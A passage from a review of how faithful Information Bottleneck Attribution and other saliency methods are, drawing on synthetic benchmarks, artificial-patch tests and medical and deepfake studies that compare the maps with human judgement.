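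precision = Σ|a·g| / Σ|a| and recall = Σ|a·g| / Σ|g|.

Suppose ten pixels matter, and a map gives a score of 1 to eight of them and to eight irrelevant pixels. The map's recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.5. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.62. A method fails the test if its F1 score is below 0.5.

IBA, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations all passed when the test counted only positive evidence and used a smoothed version of the correct map. IBA had high precision and recall, and Zhang and colleagues judge it the most faithful of the three at finding positive evidence. Grad-CAM came close, though enlarging its coarse map reduced its precision. Extremal perturbations found most of the relevant pixels but also marked many others, which may be partly because the masks had to cover 10% of the image, whatever the size of the patches.

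The smoothing matters because half of the pixels in each patch are background, scattered at random, so a coarse map can outline a patch perfectly and still have a precision of 0.5. IBA came second to LIME in a ranking of eight methods by their F1 score on positive evidence, apparently without smoothing. Extremal perturbations came fourth and Grad-CAM came last.

IBA cannot show negative evidence, and in this network every pixel of a losing colour lowers the winner's probability. If the winning colour has 40% of the coloured pixels, a perfect map of the positive evidence has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.4 on the full correct map, which gives an F1 score of 0.57. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods against the full map, and IBA came last. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and extremal perturbations, which also show only positive evidence, ranked fifth to seventh.

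IBA also did badly on a network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Every white pixel matters equally because adding or removing one changes the count. Zhang and colleagues adapted the insertion test to this task.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.883 | 0.117 |
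| Extremal perturbations | 0.785 | 0.216 |
| IBA | 0.646 | 0.353 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.501 |

IBA beat only random and constant scores. Zhang and colleagues blame the blur from enlarging a hidden layer's map, and suggest that the cross-entropy in IBA's loss suits classes better than counts. The choice of layer probably contributed, because the feature map shrinks as the network adds up pixels, and they inserted IBA's bottleneck at the twelfth counting layer but used the sixth for Grad-CAM. The task also suits IBA poorly, because the method is designed to find information the network can do without, and here the network needs every white pixel.

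Zhang and colleagues point out that their test can show that a method is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful. IBA's pass on the colour task doesn't guarantee that it works on a trained network, which recognises fur and wheels instead of exact colours. The shape of the relevant features also affects which method scores best. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) planted known features in photographs, square marks in one dataset and stripes in another. They then built two fake attribution methods, each exploiting one of these shapes. Each did very well on the dataset it was built for and poorly on the other.

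### Tests that rank the methods wrongly

Because the correct map is known in *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues could also check the usual tests of faithfulness. Trained networks behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. To imitate this, the researchers gave the colour network extra channels that respond to any colour it was not designed for and disturb the count. Insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n replaced pixels with pure black, although the background was a very dark grey. The two colours look almost the same to a person, but black activates the extra channels.

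IBA ranked second in the comparison with the correct map, but seventh on insertion and Sensitivity-n, and last on deletion. Integrated gradients ranked seventh in the comparison with the correct map, but first on both insertion and deletion.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the agreement with rank correlations, which are 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Their printed correlations don't match the rankings in the same tables, so this report includes both versions.

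| Test | With the extra channels: printed / from the rankings | Without them: printed / from the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 / −0.36 | 0.42 / 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 / −0.19 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 / 0.02 | 0.81 / 0.43 |

In both versions, every test agrees less with the correct map when unfamiliar inputs disturb the network. The two versions are not fully comparable, because the rankings with the extra channels use only positive evidence, while those without them use the full map.

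This weakens much of the evidence for IBA and its successors, including the degradation results and the deletion scores of InputIBA and CoIBA. Those scores aren't necessarily too high, since in the colour network deletion made IBA look worse than it was. Nobody knows how strongly the same effect distorts the tests on VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

### Artificial patches for a trained network

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used a network already trained on ImageNet and made artificial images for it. They started with random noise and optimised the pixels of a small patch until the network predicted a chosen class. Further terms in the loss controlled how the patch affected the network's outputs for other classes.

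For example, they put a patch for class A next to a "null" patch, which is evidence for class B but should not affect A. If Φ_A is the network's output for A, the loss for the null patch includes

(Φ_A(both patches) − Φ_A(patch A alone))² + (Φ_A(null patch alone) − Φ_A(noise alone))².

Both terms are zero only if adding the null patch leaves the output for A unchanged, whether or not the other patch is there. A faithful map for A should leave the null patch blank. In total, 1,000 such images were generated.

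Three more tests use the same technique. The first has a patch for each of two classes and checks whether the map moves to the other patch when the target class changes. The second has one patch and compares the map for that patch's class with the map for a class the patch does not affect. The third has two patches that are each enough for the same prediction, and measures the correlation between the two patches' scores.

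| Test | IBA | Grad-CAM | Extremal perturbations | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null patch (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.534 |
| A patch for each class (lower) | 0.191 | 0.176 | 0.039 | 0.344 |
| One patch, two targets (lower) | 0.295 | 0.050 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Two sufficient patches (higher) | −0.223 | 0.243 | −0.680 | 0.212 |

IBA's maps mostly leave the null patch unmarked and shift to the correct patch when the target changes. The negative correlation in the last row confirms that IBA tends to favour one of two interchangeable pieces of evidence, as in the two-dog photograph, though less strongly than extremal perturbations do. A high value in this row isn't always a good sign, since Guided Backpropagation scored 0.703 but also marked patches that had no effect.

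With only one patch in the image, IBA can highlight it even when the user asks about a class the patch does not support. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removal may select the only predictive feature, whatever the target. Another possible reason is that IBA's score gives unusual activations more bits than ordinary ones at the same noise level. A patch that strongly activates the network produces such unusual activations, so it will still stand out if the optimiser finds no evidence for the target and leaves a similar mask everywhere. If a user asks which parts of a photograph of a dog support the class "piano", IBA could therefore highlight the dog.

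The results also depend on the layer. In a ResNet, the null patch scored 0.315 and 0.311 at the first two stages, but 0.201 and 0.211 at the last two. Khakzar and colleagues therefore advise using deep layers. If they number the stages as PyTorch does, the 2020 benchmark placed its bottleneck at the end of the second stage, where the null patch gets more attribution than at later stages. But the deepest stage isn't always best for IBA. On the test with one patch and two targets, IBA scored 0.295 there and a better 0.158 one stage earlier.

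Patches on a background of noise are also very different from anything in the training data, as *AttributionLab* points out. The paper adds that nobody knows which parts of a generated patch affect the output. The test can therefore show that a map highlights the wrong patch, but not whether it highlights the right pixels within a patch.

### Soundness and completeness

Li and colleagues split faithfulness into soundness (whether the marked features are predictive) and completeness (whether the map includes all the predictive features). The patch tests suggest that IBA does better on soundness than on completeness, as one would expect, because its loss penalises every bit of information it keeps.

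They also want tests to use the size of the scores. For three features, the maps (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) give the same order of removal, so insertion and deletion rate them equally, even though the second map scores the third feature far higher relative to the others. Among the 2020 tests, degradation uses the scores only to rank the tiles, and the box test uses them only to select the top pixels. Neither checks how much more a region with 3 bits matters than one with 2 bits. Sensitivity-n does depend on the values, and its correlations were low.

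*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) also uses the terms completeness and soundness, but it tests soundness on the maps for all labels, including the wrong ones. This standard is hard for IBA to meet, because its mask can change a network's answer. The paper also reports that penalising rough masks greatly improves soundness and only slightly reduces completeness. IBA's blur also smooths its masks, but Schulz and colleagues chose the blur's width for the degradation score, which does not test wrong labels.

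### When people judge the maps

If a map marks what an expert would mark, the network may be using the same evidence as the expert, or the method may simply tend to mark conspicuous objects. If the map and the expert disagree, the map may be wrong, or the network may be using something the expert ignores. Agreement can show that a map is useful for finding lesions, but it can support a claim about the network only if separate evidence shows that the network relies on those lesions.

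This matters for the Covid-19 study by Demir and colleagues, in which four physicians preferred IBA's maps to Grad-CAM's. The physicians also rated how well IBA located the disease in the 30 scans, and most ratings were satisfactory. But Demir and colleagues had removed everything outside the lungs from the maps before showing them. If the network had relied on the edge of the scanner table, for instance, the physicians could not have seen that.

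The classifier was right in 73.9% of cases. It missed a quarter of the Covid-19 cases and raised a false alarm for 29% of the healthy ones. About 77% of the scans in the dataset show Covid-19, so always answering "Covid-19" would have been more accurate. Maps that locate the lesions well don't explain why the network misses so many Covid-19 cases.

In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images*, Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues (2023) studied a network that diagnoses types of leukaemia from many images of a patient's blood cells. The network gives each cell a weight and combines the cells into one diagnosis. The researchers adapted IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation to show which parts of a cell mattered, and tested these methods on two datasets.

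No method did best on every dataset and test. Grad-CAM did best on one dataset in both remove-and-retrain and insertion/deletion. On the other dataset, removing the areas IBA marked clearly reduced the retrained network's accuracy, but InputIBA and layer-wise relevance propagation did best on insertion/deletion.

Remove-and-retrain can give misleading results if the shape of the removed area reveals the class. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with small photographs by removing 70% of the pixels around the centre. When they moved a small part of the removed area to a position at the edge that depended on the class, the retrained network's accuracy rose from roughly 60% to 88%. Cells of different types have different shapes, so removing their marked parts could leave similar clues.

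Sadafi and colleagues also compared the maps by eye with a medical expert's annotations of a small number of cells. All four methods agreed with the expert on the first two examples, but only sometimes on the rest. IBA often marked abnormal areas around the nucleus or structures inside it, but on the other dataset it also marked neighbouring red blood cells.

Here too, the classifier limits what the comparison can prove. On the dataset with two types of leukaemia, its average accuracy was 65%, below the 68% it would get by always choosing the more common type. It did rank patients better than chance, so it had learned something about the disease. But there is little reason to expect it to use the same features as an expert, so a faithful map might well disagree with the annotations.

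*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa, 2025) applies IBA to two detectors of deepfakes (videos with faces altered or generated by AI). One detector, Xception, examines single frames. The other uses a network called VGG11 to analyse motion between frames. Both are right about 80% of the time. The researchers chose the layers for the bottleneck by picking the clearest sample maps, so they had already favoured readable maps before anyone compared the maps with human judgement.

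Eight annotators, most of them computer science PhD students, watched 27 deepfakes and chose the regions that showed each one was fake. They had six options, including the mouth, the eyes and forehead, and the visible edges of the fake. For each video, Solopova and colleagues compared the three most frequent answers with the regions IBA highlighted.

| Measure | Xception | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 50.0% |
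| Recall | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| F1 score | 45.4% | 52.7% |
| Map includes the most popular region | 63.0% | 40.7% |

They describe the agreement as moderate, but give no chance level. Choosing three of the six regions at random would give a precision of about 50%. VGG11's precision is exactly at that level and Xception's is below it, though the chance level would be somewhat lower if the annotators named fewer than three regions for some videos. A random choice would also include the most popular region about half the time. Xception's maps included it in 17 of the 27 videos and VGG11's in 11, but with so few videos, neither result is clearly different from chance.

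The maps were stable over time. In Xception's maps for the deepfakes, the highlighted areas overlapped by 82% from one frame to the next. However, successive frames look alike, and a map that always marked the middle of the picture would overlap by 100%. Solopova and colleagues also found that the maps highlighted similar areas in real and fake videos, which makes it harder to argue that IBA had located the signs of manipulation.

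None of these three studies checked independently which features its classifier used. A study could do this by training a classifier on scans in which a small mark in the corner appears only with Covid-19, then erasing the mark from the test scans. If accuracy falls sharply, the classifier relies on the mark, and a map that highlights only the lungs is wrong even if physicians prefer it.
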